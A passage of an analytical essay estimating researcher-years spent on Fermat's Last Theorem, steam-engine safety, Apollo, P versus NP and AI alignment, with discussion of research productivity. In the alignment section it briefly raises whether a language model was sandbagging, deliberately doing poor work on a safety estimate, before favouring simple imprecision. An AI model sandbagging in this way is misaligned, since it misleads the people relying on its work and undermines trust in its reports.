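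Germain worked on the theorem on and off between about 1804 and 1819, and 2 to 8 full-time years seems a reasonable estimate. Vandiver published on it from 1914 to 1954, and his range is based on 10% to 50% of full-time work over that period. For Wiles, the low value is eight years at half time, and the high value is eight full-time years plus one for Taylor. Each middle value in the table is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

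| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by others (N) | 220 | 403 | 740 | 73 to 200 |
| Researcher-years per paper (t) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 55 to 290 |
| Multiplier for unpublished work (u) | 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 63 to 240 |
| Germain (G) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 116 to 122 |
| Vandiver (V) | 4 | 9 | 20 | 113 to 129 |
| Wiles and Taylor (W) | 4 | 6 | 9 | 116 to 121 |

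The middle values give a total of about 118 researcher-years. Using all the low values gives 19 and using all the high values gives about 1,150, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the logarithms of the high-to-low ratios combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and the likely range narrows to between 40 and 430.

Time per paper accounts for half of the uncertainty in N × t × u, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. Unpublished work accounts for about a third, and the number of papers for the rest. Finding out from letters and notebooks how long a few dozen of the papers took to write would therefore improve the estimate more than spending months completing Dickson's list.

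The result can also be used to check top-down guesses. Counts of publishing mathematicians from the 1940s to the 1980s add up to roughly 3.3 million years of employment, or 980,000 researcher-years at 0.3 per year of employment. Even if all the work on Fermat had fallen in those five decades, it would have taken only one research hour in about 8,000. People have little feel for the difference between fractions that small, so someone guessing from the top down might well have said one in a thousand, which gives a total eight times too high.

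The share of researchers' time spent on Fermat's Last Theorem also varied, although the formula for cumulative effort in a growing field assumes a constant share. In 1908 the Göttingen academy announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, funded by Paul Wolfskehl's will. Corry noticed that several prominent mathematicians, including Erich Hecke, Georg Frobenius and Philipp Furtwängler, published on the theorem for the first time in the next two years. Furtwängler wrote that he published unfinished results because of the interest the prize had created. For a problem with such bursts of activity, applying today's share to the past could give a very inaccurate estimate.

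### Wiles's seven years

In the summer of 1986, Wiles heard that Ken Ribet had shown that a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The conjecture says that every elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, corresponds to a modular form, a function with unusually many symmetries. According to NOVA's *The Proof* (1997), Wiles abandoned all other research and worked in secret for seven years. He spent the first two years looking for a strategy and took the first real step in the third. He announced a proof in 1993 and spent about another year repairing an error in it, partly with Taylor.

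In the table, Wiles and Taylor account for only about 5% of the total. But if each of Dickson's 240 items took two weeks, about seven decades of published work on the theorem took about ten researcher-years, barely more than the high estimate for Wiles and Taylor. That work produced partial results and many errors, but not the proof that Wiles later found.

Short attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem never got past the preparation. According to Singh's *Who is Andrew Wiles*, David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the early twentieth century, reportedly declined to try because he would need three years of intensive study before he could begin. If he was right, 36 mathematicians who each spent a month on the problem would add three researcher-years to the total, though none of them would be ready to start. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, Wiles compares the work to exploring a dark mansion, where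 he stumbles around each room for about six months before finding the light switch.

But concentration alone was not enough. Wiles had put the problem aside as a young researcher because the available techniques were 130 years old and did not seem to reach its root. By 1986 mathematicians had linked the problem to elliptic curves, and the Abel Prize (2016) biography notes that the proof happened to need the two subjects in which Wiles had specialised. Seven years of equally intense work in 1900 would probably have yielded only a few more special cases. An estimate of total researcher-years is more useful if it also records how many people stayed with the problem for years, and when. Corry counts three such people for Fermat in over 350 years.

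### Failures and amateurs

If Wiles had given up in 1992, the published record would have shown almost nothing of his attempt. A hidden failure of that length would count as much as 55 ordinary papers in the table. But Ribet knew of no other case of someone working that long without telling anyone, so there were probably few such cases.

Corry concedes that mathematicians may have tried hard and published nothing because they got nowhere, and that this is difficult to refute. The evidence still points to a lack of interest. Henry Smith in 1876 and Edmund Landau in 1912 lectured on the open questions of number theory, and neither mentioned Fermat's Last Theorem. Hilbert left it off his famous list of problems for the twentieth century. With the other factors at their middle values, a multiplier of 5 would mean about 180 hidden researcher-years. If 2,000 mathematicians each spent a month on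 the problem, that would add up to about as many, and they would have had little reason to mention it. Thirty secret efforts on the scale of Wiles's would too, but those are hard to believe in.

Many amateurs also tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Over 620 people claimed a proof within a year after the Wolfskehl Prize was announced, according to Times Higher Education, and Corry cites more than a thousand false proofs published between 1908 and 1912. If each of those thousand proofs took between two weeks and three and a half months, amateurs spent 40 to 300 researcher-years in about four years, possibly more than professionals spent in three and a half centuries.

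An estimate of the problem's difficulty should leave out most of this, because someone who doesn't know the existing methods has almost no chance of success, and a thousand such people have hardly more. But whether to count someone's time should depend on whether they knew the methods, not on their job. Vandiver never finished high school, and Otto Grün, who worked in commerce and had no formal training in mathematics, obtained results similar to Vandiver's at roughly the same time.

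### Does work on elliptic curves count?

The estimate of 118 researcher-years counts only work that people did in order to prove Fermat's theorem, in whole or in part. It includes Wiles's work on Taniyama–Shimura, which he did to prove the theorem, but not the work of Yutaka Taniyama, who posed the original questions in 1955 and died in 1958, decades before anyone connected them to Fermat's theorem.

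A generous rule would count all the work that the proof turned out to need. The M23 record gives a rough idea of how many people that might involve, since 100 people made up a majority of the specialists in that subfield. If between 100 and 600 people worked on elliptic curves, modular forms and related subjects from 1955 to 1986, each spending 0.3 to 0.5 researcher-years per year, their work adds 930 to 9,300 researcher-years, with a middle value of about 2,900. The generous total is then about 3,000, or 26 times the strict total of 118. If the strict total is held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 9 to 80.

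A middle option is to count only direct attempts on Taniyama–Shimura, whatever their purpose. Accounts differ on how much that would add to the estimate. Wiles told NOVA that lots of people had tried to prove the conjecture, while Ribet said he was among the vast majority who thought it inaccessible and never tried. Both accounts can be right if most attempts were brief.

The argument for the generous rule is that the proof could not have existed without this work. Anyone starting from Kummer's methods would have had to do much of it first, so the strict total makes the theorem look much easier than it was. But the generous rule has no natural stopping point. Elliptic curves rest on earlier algebra and geometry, and Wiles used a nineteenth-century construction to complete the last step in 1993. Applied consistently, the rule would count most of modern mathematics as work on Fermat's Last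 Theorem, and count it again for every other theorem that uses it.

The generous rule also fails for problems that are still open, because nobody knows yet which neighbouring work will matter. Corry found that surveys of the theorem from the late 1970s mention neither Taniyama nor Goro Shimura, whose conjecture would lead to the proof less than twenty years later. In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved a different conjecture, which implied that each exponent above 3 has at most finitely many solutions without a common factor. His result looked like a major advance, but the eventual proof took a different approach. A careful estimator in 1980 would have counted the wrong neighbouring work, and anyone estimating the effort on AI alignment today faces the same problem.

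Judging work by its purpose is also difficult because people misremember purposes. Hilbert told the 1900 congress in Paris that Fermat's problem had led Kummer to invent ideal numbers, the starting point of modern algebraic number theory. Corry argues that Kummer developed them mainly to study higher reciprocity laws. The Fermat total should include years of Kummer's work if Hilbert was right, but little more than two articles if Corry is.

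The strict rule is the better default for comparing problems, with neighbouring work reported as a separate figure. A single total that mixes the two depends mostly on an arbitrary weight. For example, counting each year on elliptic curves as just 4% of a year on Fermat would double the estimate. And if one problem's total follows the strict rule while another's follows the generous one, as with the few thousand person-years sometimes given for P versus NP, a 26-fold difference between them could come entirely from the counting rules.

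## Effort totals for steam-engine safety, Apollo, P versus NP and AI alignment

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives person-year totals for three of the problems on Olah's scale and for alignment. The totals are 15,000 to 30,000 for steam-engine safety, 3.3 to 3.7 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 3,000 to 6,000 so far for P versus NP, and 3,600 to 27,000 so far for alignment. The rule for whose work to count changes from one problem to the next.

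These figures are all estimates, not counts from payrolls or timesheets. For steam engines and rockets, Claude Opus split each history into periods, guessed how many person-years each period took, and added up the guesses. The last column of the table divides each guess by the length of its period.

| Period | Work | Person-years | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | Steam: inventors, safety share only | 100–300 | 1–3 |
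| 1820–1880 | Steam: thermodynamics | 500–1,200 | 8–20 |
| 1850–1900 | Steam: materials testing, safety valves, codes | 2,000–8,000 | 40–160 |
| 1855–1900 | Steam: boiler inspectors | 10,000–20,000 | 220–440 |
| 1903–1945 | Rockets: pioneers and theory | 250–350 | 6–8 |
| 1936–1945 | Rockets: German V-2 programme | 3,000–5,250 | 330–580 |
| 1945–1960 | Rockets: American missile and engine programmes | 86,000–113,000 | 5,700–7,500 |
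| 1958–1972 | Rockets: NASA and Apollo | 3.2–3.6 million | 230,000–260,000 |

### What the steam and rocket totals include

The low figures for steam add up to 12,600 researcher-years, which the post rounds up to 15,000. The post counts only people whose main work was safety, so it excludes engine builders who occasionally improved a valve. The thermodynamics row covers Carnot, Joule, Clausius, Kelvin, Rankine and about 50 supporting scientists, at nine to 22 years of full-time work each. That looks high for Kelvin, who spent much of his career on electricity and telegraphy, but the row is only 4% of the total.

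Boiler inspectors affect the total far more, since they account for between two thirds and four fifths of the work. Without them, steam-engine safety took 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and people working on alignment may already have done more than that. An estimate for the whole job should include the inspectors, because the post predicts that alignment, like steam safety, will end with a long stretch of painstaking work after researchers know in principle what to do. The smaller figure is the better comparison for forecasting when researchers will reach that point.

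NASA's programmes from 1958 to 1972 make up about 97% of the rocketry total, so even a large error in the earlier rows would hardly change it. The figures leave out the independent Soviet programme. The V-2 row apparently covers only the German work that reached the United States, where 127 of the German programme's experts moved after the war. The author estimates that the total is about twice the work that Google and its parent company Alphabet have done in their whole history.

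The steam and rocket totals count different kinds of work, which better data would not fix. The post counts only safety work for steam but all the engineering for rockets, because safety was hard to separate from getting to the Moon at all. The author also says these choices spread the marks on Olah's scale further apart and make it more logarithmic. Apollo comes out 110 to 250 times as large as steam-engine safety, but some unknown part of that gap exists because the author chose what to count partly to widen it. Counting everyone who designed and built steam engines before 1900 would surely shrink the gap.

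### P versus NP

Opus estimated that work on P versus NP since 1971 has taken 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. Most of the uncertainty is about how much related work to count from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need.

Spread evenly over 55 years, the total comes to 55 to 110 people working at a time. If the number instead grew by 3% to 6% a year, the equivalent of 110 to 370 people would now be working on the problem full time. It is hard to believe that so many are attempting it directly, given that Epoch AI's staff could think of only five to ten serious attempts on the M23 problem. The total probably includes much work on neighbouring theory, so it is more comparable to the generous total of about 3,000 researcher-years for Fermat's Last Theorem than to the strict total of 118.

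The post also estimates that a solution would take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in total, but this estimate deserves much less weight because it depends on a guess about what fraction of the work mathematicians had already done. The author calls that guess very arbitrary. The low figure assumes that 3,000 person-years had completed half the work, and the high figure assumes that 6,000 had completed a tenth.

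In March 2026, the evidence of some progress on P versus NP was that mathematicians had ruled out three broad types of proof and that two groups thought they had a promising approach. One group worked on the permanent and the determinant, two ways of computing a number from a square grid of numbers. The determinant is easy to compute and the permanent seems to be hard, and the group hoped to prove that the permanent cannot be rewritten as a reasonably small determinant. The November 2026 proofs of VP≠VNP settled that question. Nobody could have predicted from person-year counts in March that these proofs were eight months away, and nobody knows how much closer they bring a proof of P≠NP.

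### How the range for alignment came about

The post's count for alignment starts in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. It includes academics, company and government staff, and independent researchers. People who spend more than a quarter of their time on safety are counted in proportion to that time. The main source is a count of staff at safety organisations in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). That count uses a narrower rule for whom to include, so the author asked several language models how far to scale it up.

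| Model and method | Person-years | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, keeping McAleese's narrower rule | 5,000–7,500 | 6,100 |
| ChatGPT 5.2, mainly McAleese's data | 3,500–7,900 | 5,300 |
| Claude 4.6, mainly McAleese's data | 3,800–12,600 | 6,900 |
| Opus, with further research, first try | 4,500–12,000 | 7,300 |
| Opus, with further research, second try | 5,300–8,700 | 6,800 |
| ChatGPT, with further research, first try | 9,000–23,000 | 14,400 |
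| ChatGPT, with further research, second try | 12,000–26,000 | 17,700 |

The author then took the wider rule's range of 3,500 to 26,000 person-years and added 100 to 1,200 for research on why neural networks learn as well as they do. That research plays the same role in the alignment total as thermodynamics does in the steam total. The sum is 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000.

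Taking the extremes makes the range cautious, but the two high ChatGPT estimates then affect it heavily. Four of the six estimates under the wider rule have central values between 5,300 and 7,300. The models' estimates differed mainly in the multiplier for people McAleese had missed. The author found no clear reason for the difference, which was large enough that he wondered whether one model was sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing poor work on a safety task.

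A simpler explanation is that the estimates are imprecise. The narrower rule should give a smaller total than the wider one, but Opus's lowest figure under the narrower rule is higher than the lowest figure in three of the six wider-rule estimates.

To place alignment on Olah's scale, the post estimates how far the other fields had got after the same amount of work. Steam safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but had done 12% to 25% of the work. It reached 10,000 in the 1880s and 27,000 between 1895 and some time after 1900, when the job was nearly or entirely finished. Rocketry reached 3,600 around 1945, with the V-2, and 27,000 around 1954, when the American Redstone test missile had flown 200 miles and crashed. NASA did not exist then, and most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades or generations away.

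The author judges alignment to be less advanced than steam safety was at the same effort but more advanced than rocketry was, and so places the problem between them. The range is huge, but this matters less than one might expect because rocketry went from the low end to the high end in only nine years.

The total for AI alignment depends on how much of the work is done. The author's gut feeling is 10%, or perhaps 20% excluding routine work that AI systems might take over. Dividing the effort so far by those fractions gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000 person-years, or 50,000 to 100,000 using the central estimate of that effort. This is consistent with the post's conclusion that alignment is more work than steam-engine safety and probably less than Apollo, but doesn't confirm it, because both rest on the same judgement about progress.

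A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* commented that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s, because results spread faster and tools are better. The author agreed, but replied that the 10% guess is based mostly on the last five years of alignment research, which already had those advantages. This answers the objection for the estimate of remaining work, but not for the comparison with 1870, which counts a nineteenth-century person-year the same as a modern one.

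### McAleese's count of safety staff

McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their websites, staff pages and published work and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. In September 2025 the list had 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, of whom 604 worked at the 67 organisations still active. The largest groups were the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, the evaluation organisation METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. About 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 49 non-technical organisations.

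McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 24% a year in technical organisations and 21% a year in their staff. In a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese recalls assuming growth of 28% a year in technical researchers in a 2022 model. That model predicted 484 people for 2025, a fifth fewer than the new count.

Readers objected to both ends of the series. One who remembered 2015 would have guessed at most 30 people for that year, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. The early figures are too high because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. This puts 30 of the field's 50 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just started. Overestimating the early years also understates growth, so the true growth rate is probably above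 21%.

Readers criticised the count for recent years as too low. They were surprised by the small figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. An academic who commented on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out that it measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses most Chinese institutes and university researchers who work on safety without using the label. It also overcounts some groups. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed as a non-technical organisation with 25 people, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The academic still expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting.

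Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers active in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in 2025. If each new survey includes long-active researchers whom earlier ones missed, the current survey is missing people too, and the reader estimated that the true number was 50% to 100% higher. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the constant-size assumption, which the 2022 version did not make. The correction for missing people should therefore be smaller than the reader suggested, though probably not zero.

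### Adding up McAleese's table

The table gives each organisation's staff and starting year, which is enough to recompute the total without asking a language model. Multiplying staff by years, with 2025 as a full year and closed organisations counted up to their closure, gives about 3,490 researcher-years. The growth rate leads to almost the same place. If staff grew by 21% a year to reach 604, the total is

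604 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …) = 604 × 1.21/0.21 ≈ 3,480.

The two estimates are not independent, because McAleese fitted the 21% to the same table with the same constant-size assumption.

| Assumption | Researcher-years to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every technical organisation always had its present staff | 3,490 |
| The same, without the year 2025 | 2,880 |
| Steady growth of 21% a year to 604 people | 3,480 |
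| Steady growth of 28% a year to 604 people | 2,760 |
| Each organisation grew in a straight line from one person | 1,900 |
| Present staff throughout, with non-technical organisations included | 6,350 |

McAleese's 2022 model assumes that each organisation grew in a straight line from a single person, which cuts the total almost in half. That assumption probably gives too low a figure for organisations that hired quickly and then levelled off. A fair estimate from the technical table is therefore 1,900 to 3,500 researcher-years. Another year of growth at 21% would add about 730 by the end of 2026.

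That total is well below the 5,000 to 7,500 that Opus reported for the same criteria. Opus's figure seems to include people outside the technical table, though the post does not show how Opus reached it. Including the non-technical organisations would explain the difference, since it brings the total to 6,350, near the middle of Opus's range. Raising the technical staff by the 50% to 100% that the reader suggested would also explain it, since that gives 5,200 to 7,000.

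Whether testing models counts as alignment makes little difference to the technical table's total. Organisations that McAleese classes under evaluations, security or forecasting account for only about a tenth of the researcher-years, because most of these organisations are young.

A much narrower counting rule does change the comparison. People who compare alignment with P versus NP often believe that work on current models won't apply to superhuman ones, and that progress depends on an abstract advance that few researchers are pursuing. The post's examples include decision theory, agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised reasoners) and how human brains produce motives. The organisations and individuals in McAleese's table whose category matches that description add up to only about 300 researcher-years, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, the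 relevant effort is within a factor of three of the strict estimate for Fermat's Last Theorem, and the thousands of other researcher-years are barely relevant.

### Who is missing from the count

AI companies are the clearest case of an undercount. Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises Olson's March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Roughly 200 of those staff were at OpenAI, for which McAleese's table lists 15.

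McAleese's table lists 85 people at those four companies and omits xAI. Replacing the 85 with 373 raises the technical field from 604 to 892 and the total, assuming 21% growth, from 3,480 to about 5,100. But Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role, which could mean alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, moderating content or writing policy. McAleese tried to include only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Much of the thirteenfold difference at OpenAI may therefore come from counting different kinds of jobs.

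Safety researchers at universities are harder to count directly, but their papers can be counted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of AI conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The number of safety papers roughly doubled each year, while staff in McAleese's table grew about 31% a year over the same period, from 154 to 604. Most of the new authors must work at places the table doesn't cover, unless safety researchers became many times more productive.

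If one accepted paper takes its whole team between half a researcher-year and two researcher-years, the papers of 2025 took roughly 640 to 2,600 researcher-years, compared with 604 FTEs in McAleese's table. From 2020 to 2025, the conferences accepted 2,100 to 2,400 safety papers, which took roughly 1,000 to 4,800 researcher-years. The paper count is a range because the counts for 2021 and 2022 are uncertain, at between 34 and 160 papers each. Some of this work overlaps with the work in McAleese's table. The estimates leave out effort that never appears at these conferences, such as rejected papers, forum posts and internal work at companies.

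The field's rapid growth also limits the total. If staffing had doubled every year, the total would equal only about two years of work at the present level, so reaching 26,000 researcher-years would have required some 13,000 people working full time on alignment in 2025. With steady growth of 21% a year, it would have required about 4,500, still more than seven times McAleese's count. The lower part of the post's range, from roughly 3,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, is easier to reconcile with both the staff lists and the papers. A higher total requires counting a large share of ordinary work on making models reliable as safety work.

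### All AI research

Researchers have spent far more time building AI than making it safe, but the total for AI research as a whole is even less certain. niplav (2025), an entry in a contest for Fermi estimates, puts the total at 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million. The estimate was meant to supply a number missing from the familiar argument that clever people have spent some 75 years looking for an alternative to scaling up neural networks without finding one.

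The model begins with the 10 to 12 people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, and multiplies them by four or five to allow for researchers who were not there. It then applies a growth rate to each period:

- 8% to 15% a year in ordinary times before 2012;
- between a 5% decline and 10% growth a year in the two "AI winters", 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding dried up;
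- 15% to 40% a year since 2012, when deep learning took off.

Using the geometric mean of every range, the field grows from 49 people at the start to about 7,500 in 2012 and 166,000 in 2025, for a total of about 860,000 researcher-years. Nearly 90% of those researcher-years fall in 2012 or later. The mean total is 1.7 million, about twice as high, because fast growth raises the total much more than slow growth lowers it.

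The calculation uses no headcount after 1956, so small differences in growth compound for almost seventy years. Raising ordinary growth from 8% to 15% makes the field sixteen times larger in 2012. Raising only the growth since 2012 from 15% to 40% increases the work done since then from 300,000 researcher-years to 2.1 million. A reliable count of AI researchers in any recent year would narrow the range more than refining the assumptions about the 1960s. The code also mistakenly omits the second AI winter when calculating the years 1994 to 2011, and the number of researchers then falls abruptly in 2012. At middle values, this error inflates the total by only about 4%.

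The post's range for alignment is 0.2% to 1.6% of the mean estimate of 1.7 million researcher-years for all AI research to date. The current share is surely higher, because safety research took off only recently. Multiplying the model's 166,000 researchers by 6.4%, the share of conference papers on safety, gives more than 10,000 people working on safety in 2025. This is the best argument for the high estimates of alignment effort, but it assumes that AI researchers who rarely publish are as likely to work on safety as those who publish often, and the 166,000 comes from a model with no modern data.

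### Other large projects

In the comments on the count, McAleese compared the safety field with several large technical projects, using headcounts that ChatGPT had found on the web. The headcount for Apollo was about 400,000. Opus's total for NASA implies an average of 230,000 to 260,000 people, about 60% of that figure, which is believable for a programme that expanded and shrank quickly. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though both models may have relied on the same histories of NASA.

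The other projects were much smaller. About 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres worked on the Human Genome Project between 1990 and 2003, which comes to 39,000 researcher-years if all worked full time throughout. ITER, the international fusion experiment, has had about 2,000 engineers and scientists since 2006, or at most 38,000 researcher-years by 2025. The Large Hadron Collider has had about 3,000 researchers on site since 1994, or at most 93,000 researcher-years. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine of 2020 would have taken 2,000 researcher-years if 2,000 researchers worked on it for a year. The true totals for the three long projects are probably lower, since large projects seldom begin at full size.

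McAleese took these cases as a sign that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. One reader replied that having too few people work on AI safety would be much worse than having too many. In these cases, planners could describe the finished product at the start and divide the work among teams, which may not be possible for alignment. McAleese lists Newton as the only person behind the law of gravitation, which shows that a headcount is not very informative when solving a problem depends on a new idea.

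In the table below, "implied" staffing is the total divided by the years of work at present staffing. For alignment, the assumed growth is 21% a year.

| Problem | Researcher-years | Years | Peak staffing | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 200 | 500–1,500 inspectors | Poor: one AI-made estimate, mostly inspectors |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 | About 400,000 | Fair: AI-made, but total and peak agree |
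| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 | 110–370, implied | Poor: depends on how much neighbouring theory counts |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, strict count | 40–430 | Over 350 | A handful | Fair: good record of papers, guessed hours |
| Human Genome Project | Up to 39,000 | 13 | About 3,000 | Poor: one AI-made headcount |
| Alignment, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* | 3,600–27,000 | 25 | 600–4,700, implied | Poor: extremes of six AI-made estimates |
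| Alignment, from McAleese's technical table | 1,900–3,500 | 25 | 604 | Fair: named organisations, guessed staff, many people missing |
| All AI research, niplav | 150,000–5.4 million | 69 | About 166,000, at middle values | Poor: growth rates applied to a 1956 headcount |

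## Why twice the researchers may not mean twice the progress

Researcher-years are not interchangeable, but a total counts a year of Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem the same as a year of a student's, and a year in a field of ten people the same as a year in a field of ten thousand. Researchers duplicate each other's work and use up the easiest ideas. Some steps can't start until others finish, and a small minority of researchers produce a large share of the results. Any of these can make useful effort grow much more slowly than headcount.

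### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Economists who study growth often use a research production function, which Tom Davidson and others have also applied to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, while at λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by only 41%. The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they mainly provide useful tools, and negative if they mainly use up the easy results.

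If a field grows a hundredfold, from 100 researchers to 10,000, and λ is 0.5, progress becomes only ten times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10. The average researcher then contributes a tenth as much as before. Progress therefore also depends on how the work is spread over time. Ten people working for a century and 1,000 people working for a year both put in 1,000 researcher-years, but the smaller group makes ten times as much progress.

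If a field grows at rate g, L^λ grows at only λg, so setting λ = 0.5 has the same effect on a total of past effort as halving the growth rate. If mathematics has grown by 4.3% a year, 58% of the work on the Riemann hypothesis falls in the last 20 years without this adjustment, and 36% with it. If the number of alignment staff keeps growing by 21% a year, cumulative effort doubles every 3.6 years without the adjustment and every 7.3 years with it. Accounting for duplicated work therefore brings forecasts based on effort closer to forecasts based on time.

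The other exponent determines how quickly returns fall as knowledge builds up. If λ is 1, φ is below 1 and the field started with almost no knowledge, integrating the function gives

A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) δ E,

where E is cumulative effort. Doubling A therefore takes 2^(1−φ) times as much cumulative effort, which is twice as much at φ = 0 and four times as much at φ = −1.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure how fast returns to research fall. For each industry or product, it divides the growth rate of some output by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. In its most famous example, computer chips, chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.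 By this measure, research productivity in chips has halved about every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in medicine partly by the number of new compounds that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. According to their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), drug companies' research effort grew ninefold after 1970, while approvals showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, and in 2014 it was still down by a factor of five. Because counting approvals gives minor and major drugs equal weight, they also looked at death rates from cancer and heart disease, and measured research effort by the number of publications on each disease.

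For crops, they compared spending on seed research with yields, which roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table gives some of the appendix's results, adjusted for the possibility that graduates have become less able over time. This adjustment makes the declines about one percentage point a year smaller than in the main estimates. β is 1 − φ, estimated with λ fixed at 1, and the last column is calculated from β.

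| Output | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Cumulative effort needed to double the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Productivity of US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yield, first measure of research | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
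| Corn yield, second measure of research | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 | 14 times |
| Cotton yield, first measure of research | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Cotton yield, second measure of research | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | Research productivity rose |

Research productivity fell quickly for both chips and corn, but chip density grew so fast that each doubling took only 15% more cumulative effort. Corn needed at least 14 times as much. The exponent varies too widely for forecasters to use an average value for alignment. Cotton is also an exception to the paper's conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find in every area it covers.

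*Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) cites a halving of research productivity every 13 years in the American economy as a whole, so research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that found a decline outside the United States too.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters a great deal for chips, whose density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Each researcher added far more transistors at the end of that period than at the start, even though the percentage gain per researcher fell sharply.

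A more recent criticism separates finding ideas from profiting from them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the part of firms' growth that patents did not explain fell. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In that case, much of the measured decline would be weak evidence about conjectures, which nobody has to sell. But firms may be patenting smaller inventions than they used to, so more patents may not mean more knowledge.

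Even where the decline is real, the figures do not show how much of it comes from duplicated work and how much from ideas getting harder to find. If λ were 0.5, an 18-fold increase in chip researchers would have produced only 4.2 times as much useful work, and ideas would have become 4.2 times harder to find instead of 18 times. Bloom and colleagues mention Akcigit and Liu's suggestion that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends, which is one possible sign of duplication.

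Patent disputes are evidence against growing duplication. In the nineteenth century, up to one in twenty American patents involved rival inventors who claimed the same invention at about the same time. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate has since fallen by 98%. It also compares the text of more than 11 million patents and finds that inventions have become less alike, though an older method based on word frequencies gives the opposite result. In the paper's model, inventors who spread out duplicate each other's work less often but also learn less from each other, and this accounts for roughly 40% of the long-run decline in research productivity. Extra researchers can therefore add less than expected even when nobody repeats anyone else's work.

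### Work that has to happen in order

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time. Capable newcomers with their own plans tend to start in new directions. Paul Christiano's research did little to speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy did little to speed up either. Soares thought that assistants and operational support might make one of these leaders about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get multiple leaders to pursue the same plan, and all had failed.

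Soares didn't blame anyone for this, because the space of possible approaches is large and the few people with an intuition to guide them through it rarely share the same one. But it suggests that recruiting more of them saves little time. In his deliberately crude model, every approach works, but only after 30 years of study, so the first success comes 30 years after the first researcher began, no matter how many others join. He acknowledged that real approaches take different amounts of time, so newcomers help somewhat.

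Several readers thought this concession undermined the argument, because if nobody knows how long each path is, every extra researcher adds a chance of finding a short one. One reader worked out what happens if path lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 years. The expected wait for the first of n researchers to finish is then 30/n years, the same as if they had divided a single 30-year project among them.

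That distribution is too generous because it allows a path to end as early as the first week. A compromise is to assume that every path takes ten years plus a random time that averages 20. In each column of the table below, one person working alone would need 30 years on average.

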